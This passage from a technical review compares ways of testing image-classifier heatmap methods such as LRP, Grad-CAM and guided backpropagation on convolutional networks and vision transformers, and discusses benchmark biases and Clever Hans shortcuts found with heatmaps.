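Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white images that show where the deleted pixels were. For one method its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. They describe the leak with mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another:

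$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

Here $x'$ is the altered photograph, $C$ the class and $M$ the mask. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only $I(x';C \mid M)$, the information in the remaining pixel values, but the left side also includes $I(M;C)$, the information in the mask. The last term would offset $I(M;C)$ if the mask could not be inferred from the altered photograph. With a fixed fill colour, a network can easily detect which pixels are missing, so the last term is close to zero and almost nothing offsets $I(M;C)$.

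The Birdsnap figures from Hooker and colleagues fit this account. Accuracy rose from 55.47% with half of the pixels removed by guided backpropagation to 59.76% with 90% removed. The remaining pixel values cannot have gained information, so the shape of the deleted area probably helped.

### ROAD and the preference for smooth maps

Rong and colleagues propose a replacement called ROAD (Remove And Debias). They fill each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve for all the unknown values together. The filled pixels blend in with the photograph, so the mask is harder to recognize.

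With a fixed fill colour, the ranking of the methods when the most relevant pixels were removed first had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the ranking when the least relevant were removed first. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. The new fill also made retraining largely unnecessary. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Skipping retraining cut the computing time to about 1% of ROAR's.

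These experiments covered eight methods, all versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, so they do not compare LRP with Grad-CAM. Ordinary guided backpropagation did badly under both removal orders. Rong and colleagues made the results more consistent, as the correlations show, but the tests could still share a bias.

One such bias concerns smoothness. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but two later papers included it in ROAR tests on CIFAR-10. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among the methods that clearly beat the rest. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), deleting the pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone, while Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods. The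 paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smoothness, so they smoothed their own maps, and the difference nearly disappeared.

Song and colleagues tested the suspicion directly. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, they deleted pixels without using any heatmap, either as scattered single pixels or as one random rectangle:

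| Pixels replaced | Scattered at random | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

A retrained network can guess an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't recover a bird hidden by a rectangle. Deleting the rectangle therefore gets a far better ROAR result than deleting scattered pixels, even though neither deletion contains any information about the original network.

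They then blurred existing heatmaps slightly. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. The stripe example suggests that ROAD doesn't remove this bias because it fills deleted pixels using their neighbours, which restores scattered deletions better than solid ones. The effect of blurring on Grad-CAM was inconclusive, presumably because its maps are already smooth.

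Some of the improvement may be real, because blurring can bring out regions that the heatmap had already located, as it did in the grid test of Rao and colleagues. Song and colleagues therefore go a little too far in arguing that the improvement must be an artefact because blurring cannot add information about a network it has no access to. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of bias because they contained no such regions to bring out.

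A good ROAR or ROAD result for Grad-CAM therefore does not show that it is more faithful than a pixel-level method. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of smoothness next to each result. On their three collections, differences in smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

### Scenes with a known object

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested heatmaps without altering the images. They used computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey surface, and a network that answers questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The heatmap for this question should fall on the sphere, whose exact outline they knew. They converted each heatmap's values to positive numbers, then scored the heatmap in two ways.

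Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies on the object, much like the localization score in the grid test. Rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-valued pixels that lie on the object, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the object. Suppose an object has two pixels with values of 5 and 1, and the four pixels around it have values of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Mass accuracy is 6/10. The two highest values are 5 and 2, and only the 5 is on the object, so rank accuracy is 1/2.

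The network answered 98.2% of 39,761 simple questions correctly, and the table gives the average scores for only the correct answers. The two columns on the right cover only objects of more than 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass | Rank | Mass, large objects | Rank, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
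| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Grad-CAM's poor result is partly due to its low resolution. If an object covers 10 × 10 pixels and lies within a single 16 × 16 square, a map that highlights only that square has a mass accuracy of 100/256, or 0.39. Interpolation spreads the values further, which lowers the score more. For large objects, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy was as high as the plain gradient's.

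The network's design probably hurt Grad-CAM too. The network uses the question only after the last convolutional layer, so the feature maps are the same for every question about a scene. If two spheres activate the same feature map, Grad-CAM cannot pick out the one in the question, just as it could not separate the two butterflies in the disconnected grid. HiResCAM would avoid this at the same resolution, so the test doesn't separate the effects of the coarse grid and of averaging gradients.

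Grad-CAM also had a less visible disadvantage. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the red, green and blue values of a pixel-level map and reported the best. For mass accuracy, squaring worked best. Squaring makes a map more concentrated. If the object has a value of 3 and three pixels outside it have 1 each, squaring raises mass accuracy from 0.5 to 0.75. Grad-CAM has no colour channels to combine, so its values weren't squared. Rank accuracy is the fairer comparison here, and LRP still leads on it by a wide margin.

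Each method was also tuned on the benchmark itself. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 for mass with the best baseline image, but only 0.27 with a black one. These scores are best cases, because an ordinary photograph comes with no outline to tune against.

The benchmark assumes that the network bases its answer on the object in the question. To support this, Arras and colleagues looked only at questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.87. This argument is partly circular because it uses heatmaps to confirm which part of the image the network used. Hiding the other objects and checking whether the answer changes would be a more independent test. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that shadows, which lie outside the objects' outlines, might help the network recognize shapes.

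An object's outline is a harder target than one quarter of a photograph grid, so LRP's result is good evidence that it can separate neighbouring objects. But as in the grid test, the score does not depend on which details the map marks inside the target.

### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure which parts of a bird their network uses instead of assuming it. They created 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can render the bird in any test image again without its beak. They take the resulting drop in the class score as the beak's importance and compare it with the total relevance that a heatmap assigns to the beak.

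The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce a kind of image that is new to the network. This solves the main problem of ordinary deletion tests without ROAR's retraining step, so the test uses the same network that produced the heatmap. But the training data are unusual, and a method might behave differently on a network trained on complete birds.

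Removing one part at a time works well only if each part affects the score separately, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true of real networks. Suppose a network recognizes a species by its beak or its tail, using whichever gives stronger evidence, and each alone gives a score of 4. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 4, but removing both reduces it to zero. The measured importance of each part is therefore zero, and a heatmap that marks both would appear wrong. For this reason, other tests in the benchmark remove or keep whole sets of parts.

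The choice of parts also sets the level of detail that the test measures. A coarse map may not separate an eye from the beak beside it, but moving relevance around within a wing doesn't change the result. Adding up the relevance in each part favours large parts. If a heatmap has the same value everywhere, a wing of 900 pixels gets thirty times the importance of an eye of 30 pixels.

### Features that help without predicting the label

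Other tests base the right answer on the data instead of the network. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. Many popular heatmap methods fail this test because they highlight suppressor variables, which have no association with the label but help a model remove noise from other features.

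Suppose an object's brightness depends on its class, but the lighting varies between photographs. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of the object (signal plus lighting) and $x_2$ the brightness of a bare wall (lighting alone). The best score is $x_1 - x_2$. With a signal of 3 and lighting of 2, the inputs are 5 and 2 and the score is 3. Gradient × input and LRP-0 both give the map (5, −2), so the wall receives relevance even though its brightness can't be used by itself to identify the class.

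*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for this effect and finds that keeping only the highest-ranked features usually does not fix it. In the example, stronger lighting makes the problem worse. When the lighting is 20, the map is (23, −20), and the wall looks almost as important as the object.

Whether this is an error depends on what the heatmap is for. The network uses the wall, and covering it with black would raise the score from 3 to 5, so a faithful heatmap should mark it. But a reader who sees the wall highlighted may wrongly conclude that it indicates the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns about the same mistake with protected attributes such as sex or ethnicity. A model may give such an attribute a large weight only because this removes the attribute's influence from other features.

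The z+ rule gives (3, 0) in this example and seems to avoid the problem, but only because the wall's contribution is negative. If stronger lighting made the object look darker, so that $x_1$ were signal minus lighting, the best score would be $x_1 + x_2$ and the z+ rule would assign relevance to the wall too.

### Why the rankings conflict

| Test | LRP | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
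| Deletion on three photograph collections, 2015 | Best of three methods | Not tested | Not tested |
| ROAR on ImageNet, 2018 | Not tested | Worse than random from 30% upwards | Not tested |
| CLEVR-XAI, mass accuracy, 2020 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| ROAR on CIFAR-10, 2021 | Not tested | No loss of accuracy until 70% removed | Among the best |

Much of the disagreement about Grad-CAM comes from its resolution. Its solid patches help it when pixels are removed and the network is retrained, because the network can fill in scattered gaps. They hurt it when the target is the exact outline of a small object, so neither result measures faithfulness separately from resolution.

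For guided backpropagation, the difference probably comes from how the two tests measure success. Its maps consist largely of edges, and CLEVR-XAI counts an edge of the right object as fully correct. In ROAR, a retrained network may still recognize the object from the pixels beside the removed edge. CLEVR-XAI also allowed dropping the signs of the heatmap values, which had improved guided backpropagation's results in ROAR.

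Arras and colleagues attribute the conflict to the other tests, which alter the images or the network, while theirs changes neither. This is a fair criticism of ROAR. It is less convincing against the randomization tests, which guided backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed, because a heatmap can highlight the right object without depending on the weights that turn the object's features into an answer.

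The results for LRP seem to conflict even more sharply. Sixt and colleagues found that the z+ rule loses information about the class when applied in every layer, yet the best version of LRP on CLEVR-XAI used the z+ rule in every layer above the pixels. Arras and colleagues, whose network had 12 layers, suggest that this loss may matter mainly in very deep networks, but Sixt and colleagues had already found it in a network with six layers.

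A better explanation is that CLEVR-XAI varies the target by changing the question. A different question changes the activations in the upper layers, and the z+ rule divides relevance according to the activations. The heatmap can therefore move from the sphere to the cube even if the backward pass gives the same result whichever answer it starts from. Arras and colleagues computed heatmaps only for the answer the network gave, so their scores don't show whether the map for "metal" would differ from the map for "rubber".

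## Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks, but many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them through attention. This architecture affects the resolution of a heatmap and the rules needed to compute it.

### Patches, tokens and attention

The standard vision transformer ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. A linear layer turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Attention ignores the order of tokens, so the network adds a positional encoding to mark where each patch came from. An extra token, the class token, corresponds to no patch but collects information from the other tokens, and the network computes the class scores from it.

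In an attention layer, every token produces a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Token $i$ compares its query with the key of token $j$, softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of the values:

$$Z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{Z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{Z_{ik}}}, \qquad O_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query. Suppose the class token's scores for two patches are 1.1 and 0. Softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the patches' values are 4 and 8, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

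Later designs change this scheme. Swin computes attention within small windows and merges neighbouring tokens, so its grid shrinks to 7 × 7. EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with linear attention, which requires less computation.

### What the older methods need

A vision transformer's first layer turns each image patch into a single token, so later layers have no separate positions within a patch. A map with one value per token therefore has 196 values on ViT-B/16, four times as many as a Grad-CAM map on ResNet50. Gradients and LRP relevance can be propagated back to the pixels, but all the spatial detail within each patch then comes from a single linear layer.

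Guided backpropagation is harder to apply to transformers because its rule applies at ReLUs. Many transformers instead use GELU, a smooth activation function that turns an input of −0.5 into about −0.15, where ReLU would give zero. The neuron still affects the score, so it is no longer clear what counts as "active". Someone could still block negative signals at each GELU, but this would be a new method, and negative signals would still pass through the attention layers.

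Grad-CAM needs a late layer whose features form a spatial grid and have nonzero gradients. The final patch tokens in ViT-B/16 form a grid, but their gradient is zero because the class score depends only on the class token. The usual solution is to compute the map at the input to the last block, where the patch tokens can still affect the class token through attention.

LRP needs rules for softmax, for products of two activations and for layer normalization, which subtracts a token's average and divides by its standard deviation. Layer normalization turns both of the tokens (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1), so scaling a token up doesn't change the output. The total of gradient × input measures the effect of this scaling, so the relevances below the layer add up to zero, however high the class score is. LRP can avoid this by treating the standard deviation as a constant.

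### Passing relevance through attention

The best-known set of rules for transformers is AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, describe how it handles attention. When the network multiplies attention weights by values, AttnLRP gives half of each product's relevance to the weight and half to the value. For softmax, it uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which simplifies to

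$$R_{Z_{ij}} = Z_{ij}\Big(R_{A_{ij}} - A_{ij}\sum_k R_{A_{ik}}\Big).$$

In the example, the two patches contribute 3 and 2 to the output of 5. If the output's relevance is also 5, the values receive relevances of 1.5 and 1, and so do the attention weights. The softmax rule then gives the first comparison a relevance of 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or about −0.41, and the second a relevance of 0. The first relevance is negative because more attention to the first patch would pull the output down from 5 towards 4. AttnLRP splits the −0.41 equally between the query and the key.

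The attention weights have a total relevance of 2.5, but only −0.41 reaches the comparisons. The difference goes to the constant in the Taylor expansion, which has no location in the photograph. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that only 0.29 of the relevance remained with this rule. A simpler rule, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values, which gives the patches relevances of 3 and 2. It kept 0.82 of the relevance, but the map no longer explains why the network attended to a patch.

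### Relevance and leaving an input out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You et al.) compared relevance scores on text models with the change in output when one input at a time was removed. CP-LRP agreed with these measurements better than AttnLRP did, particularly in the middle and later layers, so propagating relevance through the softmax seems to have added error.

They also traced part of the problem to the equal split of products. Suppose a network multiplies three activations $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the result has a relevance of 8. If the network computes $(ab)c$, then $c$ receives 4 and the others receive 2 each. If it computes $a(bc)$, then $a$ receives 4, even though the product is the same. This matters for linear attention, which saves time by changing the order in which the network multiplies queries, keys and values.

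A rule that conserves relevance can still disagree with the measured effect of removing a patch. In the two-patch example, deleting the first patch leaves only the second, so the output rises from 5 to 8. Deleting the second lowers it to 4. The drops in output are therefore −3 and 1, while CP-LRP gives 3 and 2. CP-LRP correctly describes how the average was put together, but anyone who uses its map to predict the effect of deleting the first patch will expect the output to fall when it actually rises.

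The experiments used text, so they don't show how large the disagreement is for photographs. But vision transformers contain the same attention layers, and there is no obvious reason why the problem would disappear.

### Relevance for position

A token also contains its positional encoding, which earlier LRP rules for transformers ignored. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) shows that this violates conservation. Suppose one entry of a token is 4, with 3 from the patch and 1 from the position. If the entry's relevance is 8, then 6 belongs to the patch and 2 to the position, and a map of the patch content alone omits the position's 2.

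The correction that Bakish and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 keeps both parts. For position encodings that the network adds at the input, the correction divides relevance in proportion to the two contributions, as in this example. Rotary encodings instead rotate the queries and keys in every attention layer by an angle that depends on position. For these, the rule assigns half of the rotated query's relevance and half of the rotated key's to the rotation, and it keeps a separate record for each layer. The final map sums the positive relevance for content and position.

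They tested the correction on three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer with the same basic design as ViT. In one test, they deleted the least relevant pixels first, so a good map should keep accuracy high. The area under the accuracy curve rose from 52.2 with AttnLRP to 55.0 with the correction for the largest model, and from 43.8 to 50.1 for the smallest. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons, though by at most 1.2 points. The corrected maps also matched object outlines slightly better, with pixel accuracy up by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points.

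In Bakish and colleagues' example images, relevance from position alone spread over whole animals, while AttnLRP highlighted scattered patches. They suggest that position captures structure and larger regions. They may be right, but a learned positional encoding is the same for every photograph, and covering a patch doesn't remove it. A patch that is bright because of its position shows that the network used the location, but not necessarily anything visible there. The underlying rules conserve relevance, but the final map no longer adds up to the class score because the negative values are discarded.

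For a reader who wants to know which pixels mattered, two separate maps would be safer than the sum.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested whether rankings of heatmap methods on convolutional networks carry over to transformers. They ran 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers or hybrids, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout, each with an exact outline of the object.

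The pointing score is the share of photographs in which the heatmap's highest value falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random point scores 0.61. The mask score is stricter: it is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies inside the object's exact outline, and a random map scores 0.18. VarGrad, in the last column, uses the variance of the gradient across noisy copies of the photograph.

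| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing | Gradient × input, pointing | Grad-CAM, mask | Gradient × input, mask | VarGrad, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
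| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM has perfect pointing scores, but its heatmaps match the objects' exact outlines much less well. On Swin-B, about half of the heatmap lies outside the object. Some of this is unavoidable because each cell is 32 pixels wide. But gradient × input, which has a value for every pixel, still did worse than Grad-CAM on six of the eight networks. No tested method scored above 0.60 on any network, so none traced the objects well, whether its grid was coarse or fine.

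For the pointing score, the rank correlation between networks averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean that every network ranks the methods identically. It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. The rankings are probably a little more stable than these figures suggest, because eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50 and their order there depends on differences of a few hundredths. Differences that small cannot explain Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 to 0.55.

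Nishankar and colleagues also tested faithfulness correlation, a common measure that replaces small random sets of pixels and checks whether the score changes more when those pixels have higher heatmap values. The averages ran only from −0.072 to 0.085, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods. This is unsurprising because each set contained 224 features, at most 0.45% of the photograph, and there were only 20 sets per image. Correlations computed from 20 unrelated pairs of numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the observed values varied by 0.22 to 0.25. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust this version of the test, but it isn't evidence that all the heatmaps are equally faithful.

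Another faithfulness measure in the benchmark gave Grad-CAM a positive score on ResNet-50 (0.229) and a negative one on MaxViT-S (−0.093).

The benchmark provides little direct evidence about LRP and none about guided backpropagation, which it did not test. It excluded classic LRP because the standard software does not support some layers in these networks. It tested AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16, where the pointing score was 0.83, and left it out of the mask test. Nishankar and colleagues also took absolute values of every heatmap before scoring it, which can hurt gradient and LRP maps but does not affect Grad-CAM.

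### Why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT

The benchmark and the HiLRP preprint share four authors but explain this failure differently. *HiLRP* states that EfficientViT has no late spatial grid, which leaves Grad-CAM without a suitable feature map. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports a 7 × 7 grid, the same size as Swin's, and attributes the failure to linear attention, which lets every location use information from the whole photograph.

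The benchmark is more convincing in its claim that the grid exists. It checked the dimensions of the layer's output, and both preprints report Grad-CAM scores for EfficientViT, which can't be computed without some grid.

The cause of the failure is less certain. Across 20 photographs, activations varied about half as much between locations in EfficientViT as in Swin, which fits the idea that linear attention spreads information out. But tokens in ViT-B/16 can also draw on the whole photograph, and Grad-CAM still scored 0.93 on that model. Comparing two otherwise identical networks, one with softmax attention and one with linear attention, would isolate the effect of the attention type.

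### Four types of operation

Working out new LRP rules for every transformer is slow, and AttnLRP has none for several of the designs in the benchmark. *HiLRP* tries to avoid this work by reducing the networks to four types of operation:

- A linear map multiplies activations by fixed weights. HiLRP uses the γ rule here.
- A product multiplies two sets of activations, as when attention weights multiply values. HiLRP holds the attention weights fixed and sends the relevance through the values, as in CP-LRP.
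- A normalization or gate scales activations by a number that it computes from them. HiLRP treats this number as a constant.
- A reindexing step moves activations without combining them, and the relevance simply moves back with them.

Patch merging in Swin, for example, concatenates four neighbouring tokens and multiplies the result by a weight matrix. This is a reindexing step followed by a linear map, so it needs no rule of its own. If every step conserves relevance, the whole chain does too. A network with a different kind of operation, such as the recurrence in state-space models, would need a fifth rule.

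To check conservation, the preprint divides the total relevance at the input by the class score. A result of 1 means the map accounts for the whole score. For comparison, the preprint extends AttnLRP to the same networks by using ordinary gradients wherever AttnLRP has no rule.

| Network | Extended AttnLRP, pointing | Extended AttnLRP, total relevance | HiLRP, pointing | HiLRP, total relevance |
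|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The zero totals come from normalization layers without a suitable rule, as in the earlier example with (3, 1) and (6, 2). The maps still localize well because the pointing score depends only on where the highest value lies. A map with values of 5, −2 and −3 adds up to zero, but the 5 can still lie on the object. Localization tests alone therefore can't show that the map no longer divides up the class score.

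HiLRP's own totals are better, but on EfficientViT-B1 the pixels account for only 13% of the class score. According to the preprint, conservation is exact between tokens and approximate at the pixels, where the $\gamma$ rule loses some relevance. The preprint also reports that on EfficientViT-B2 the choice of $\gamma$ affects both conservation and the look of the map. So the theory describes the steps between tokens better than it describes the pixel-level heatmap that people see.

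HiLRP's pointing score of 0.97 on EfficientViT-B2 is far above Grad-CAM's 0.55, but several other methods also did well. SmoothGrad and VarGrad scored 0.92, and the extended AttnLRP scored 0.93 even though its relevance had collapsed to zero. The objects are also mostly large and central. According to the preprint, a fixed blob in the middle of the image comes close to the maximum pointing score. On ViT-B/16, HiLRP reached only 0.70, below AttnLRP and Grad-CAM.

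The sample size is also in doubt. Grad-CAM's scores are identical in the two preprints, but the benchmark used 1,000 photographs, while *HiLRP* gives 100 for its full comparison and 1,000 for its main localization results. A score of 0.55 would differ clearly from the random score of 0.61 with 1,000 photographs, but not with 100, where its standard error is about 0.05.

A comparison with Shapley values provides better evidence for HiLRP. Shapley values measure the importance of each image segment by adding segments in many random orders and averaging how much each one changes the score. On 50 photographs, HiLRP's rank correlation with the Shapley values for EfficientViT-B2 was 0.417, compared with 0.077 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-T it was 0.528 against 0.515, which is no real difference. Unlike the pointing score, this test measures what affects the network's output. It supports the regions HiLRP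 highlights on EfficientViT, but it can't measure the accuracy of detail within a segment.

### Comparing heatmaps with human gaze

In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared heatmaps with eye-tracking records for birds, chest X-rays and faces. They used Grad-CAM and two related methods on ResNet-50, a relevance method that gives one value per patch on ViT-Base, and a version of LRP on Vision Mamba, a state-space model. None of the networks was trained on the gaze data.

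Stefani and colleagues used a different heatmap method for each type of network, so a difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base could come from the network, the method or the resolution. They also enlarged the photographs to 448 × 448 pixels, which gives Grad-CAM a 14 × 14 grid on ResNet-50 instead of the 7 × 7 grid at the usual size. If their heatmaps match gaze better than those in a study with smaller photographs, the finer grid alone could explain the improvement.

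The most informative comparison kept the heatmap method and the architecture the same. Stefani and colleagues trained all the weights of one ViT-Base on the X-rays and froze nearly all the pretrained weights of another. On the test images, the frozen network's heatmaps overlapped more with a radiologist's gaze (0.65 against 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match), but it classified fewer X-rays correctly (73.8% against 81.3%). A heatmap can therefore match human gaze more closely when the classifier is less accurate. Stefani and colleagues caution against treating resemblance to human gaze as proof of a better method.

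A map can also score high on the overlap measure without matching gaze closely. Vision Mamba's maps had an overlap of 0.82 with gaze on the X-rays, but their linear correlation with it was −0.01. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the maps mark the right region but not how strongly each part of it matters, but a nearly uniform map could produce the same two scores. If gaze falls on four areas in shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, a map with 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.24 has zero correlation with it but scores 0.98 on another overlap measure from the study. High overlap with a broad gaze pattern is therefore weak evidence even that a map marks the right region, and it can't show which parts of the X-ray the network used.

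## What fine-grained heatmaps have shown in practice

Researchers can also judge a heatmap by whether it reveals something new about a model, and whether a coarser map would have revealed it too. Pixel-level maps have helped them find several hidden flaws in classifiers, but only some of these flaws required fine detail to find.

### Small structures in tissue images

*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* makes a detailed practical case for pixel-level maps. The researchers trained three GoogLeNet convolutional networks, one each for skin, breast and lung cancer, to recognize tumours in 200 × 200 pixel patches of microscope images of stained tissue. They made LRP maps using the z+ rule in the convolutional layers. A pathologist labelled about 8,500 individual cells in larger test images.

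They then trained some networks on deliberately flawed data to see whether the heatmaps would reveal the flaws. In one experiment, they replaced a 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner of every cancer patch with a single colour close to that of the stain. In some patches the square was hardly visible. The network trained on these patches reached a test accuracy of 100%, but its heatmaps highlighted the square instead of the tissue, and the heatmap of a single patch was enough to reveal the problem.

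GoogLeNet's last spatial layer has one cell for every 32 × 32 pixels, so the planted square covers only 2.4% of a Grad-CAM cell. Grad-CAM could still highlight that cell, and a bright corner in every cancer patch would look suspicious. But the map wouldn't show whether the network relied on the square or on the tissue around it, and someone checking the corner could easily miss a stain-coloured square. If the square lay next to a tumour cell, a coarse map would probably raise no suspicion. The study reports no Grad-CAM maps for the flawed network, so this argument rests on resolution alone.

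Two other flaws were large enough for a coarse map to show:

- **Labels based on the central cell.** In a set of 2,116 patches, the label depended only on the cell in the middle. The network learned to concentrate on the middle of each patch and sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. When the researchers trained on random crops instead, relevance spread more evenly, and the heatmaps separated cancer cells from other cells about 5% better.
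- **A missing type of tissue.** The researchers left dead (necrotic) tissue out of the training data. The network then mistook large parts of it for cancer, and half of the necrotic regions they examined received positive relevance.

The fine detail also led to an unplanned discovery about the skin cancer network, which classified whole patches well but whose heatmaps were less accurate for single cells. The researchers traced this to two of five test images, in which immune cells inside the tumour had received small positive relevances. Without those two images, the area under the curve for recognizing cancer cells was 94%, where 50% is chance. On a coarse map, the immune cells would have been hard to separate from the cancer cells beside them.

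The network may have learned that immune cells indicate cancer, since the two often occur together. But the z+ rule could also have spread some relevance from the cancer cells to their neighbours. Testing the network on images of immune cells without any tumour would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The researchers also found high relevance on parts of the cell nucleus that pathologists examine, such as the nucleolus and the nuclear membrane. This is weaker evidence, because Sixt and colleagues found that the pattern within a region hardly depends on the class when the convolutional layers use this kind of rule. The cell-level measurements don't test this finding about the nucleus, because they average relevance over a circle around each cell.

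### Source tags, padding and pinball

The horse classifier in the first section, which relied on a watermark, resembles a real one. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a Fisher vector classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007 (9,963 photographs). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

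About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag in the lower left corner, and the Fisher vector classifier's LRP maps were brightest on that tag. The maps for a neural network with similar accuracy mainly highlighted the horse and rider. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the difference by editing the photographs. Removing the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

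These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because they show directly that the tag affected the decision. LRP was useful here mainly because it works on a Fisher vector classifier, which has no convolutional feature maps for Grad-CAM to use. The tag was in a corner, away from the horse, so finding it didn't require pixel-level detail.

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a partly automatic method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

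1. Compute an LRP map for every photograph of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which looks for groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble the rest.
4. Use the clustering's eigenvalues, a sorted list of numbers, to judge how distinct the groups are. If the list begins 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.6, the jump after the fourth number suggests four distinct groups.
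5. Inspect examples from each group.

For horses, the method found four groups of heatmaps. One highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted source tags, one in portrait-format photographs and the other in landscape-format ones.

SpRAy also revealed a flaw in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

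People can therefore overlook a cue they don't expect, even when a heatmap highlights it. SpRAy found the cue by removing the fine detail from many maps and then comparing them. This discovery is evidence that LRP can locate relevant regions, but not that high resolution is necessary.

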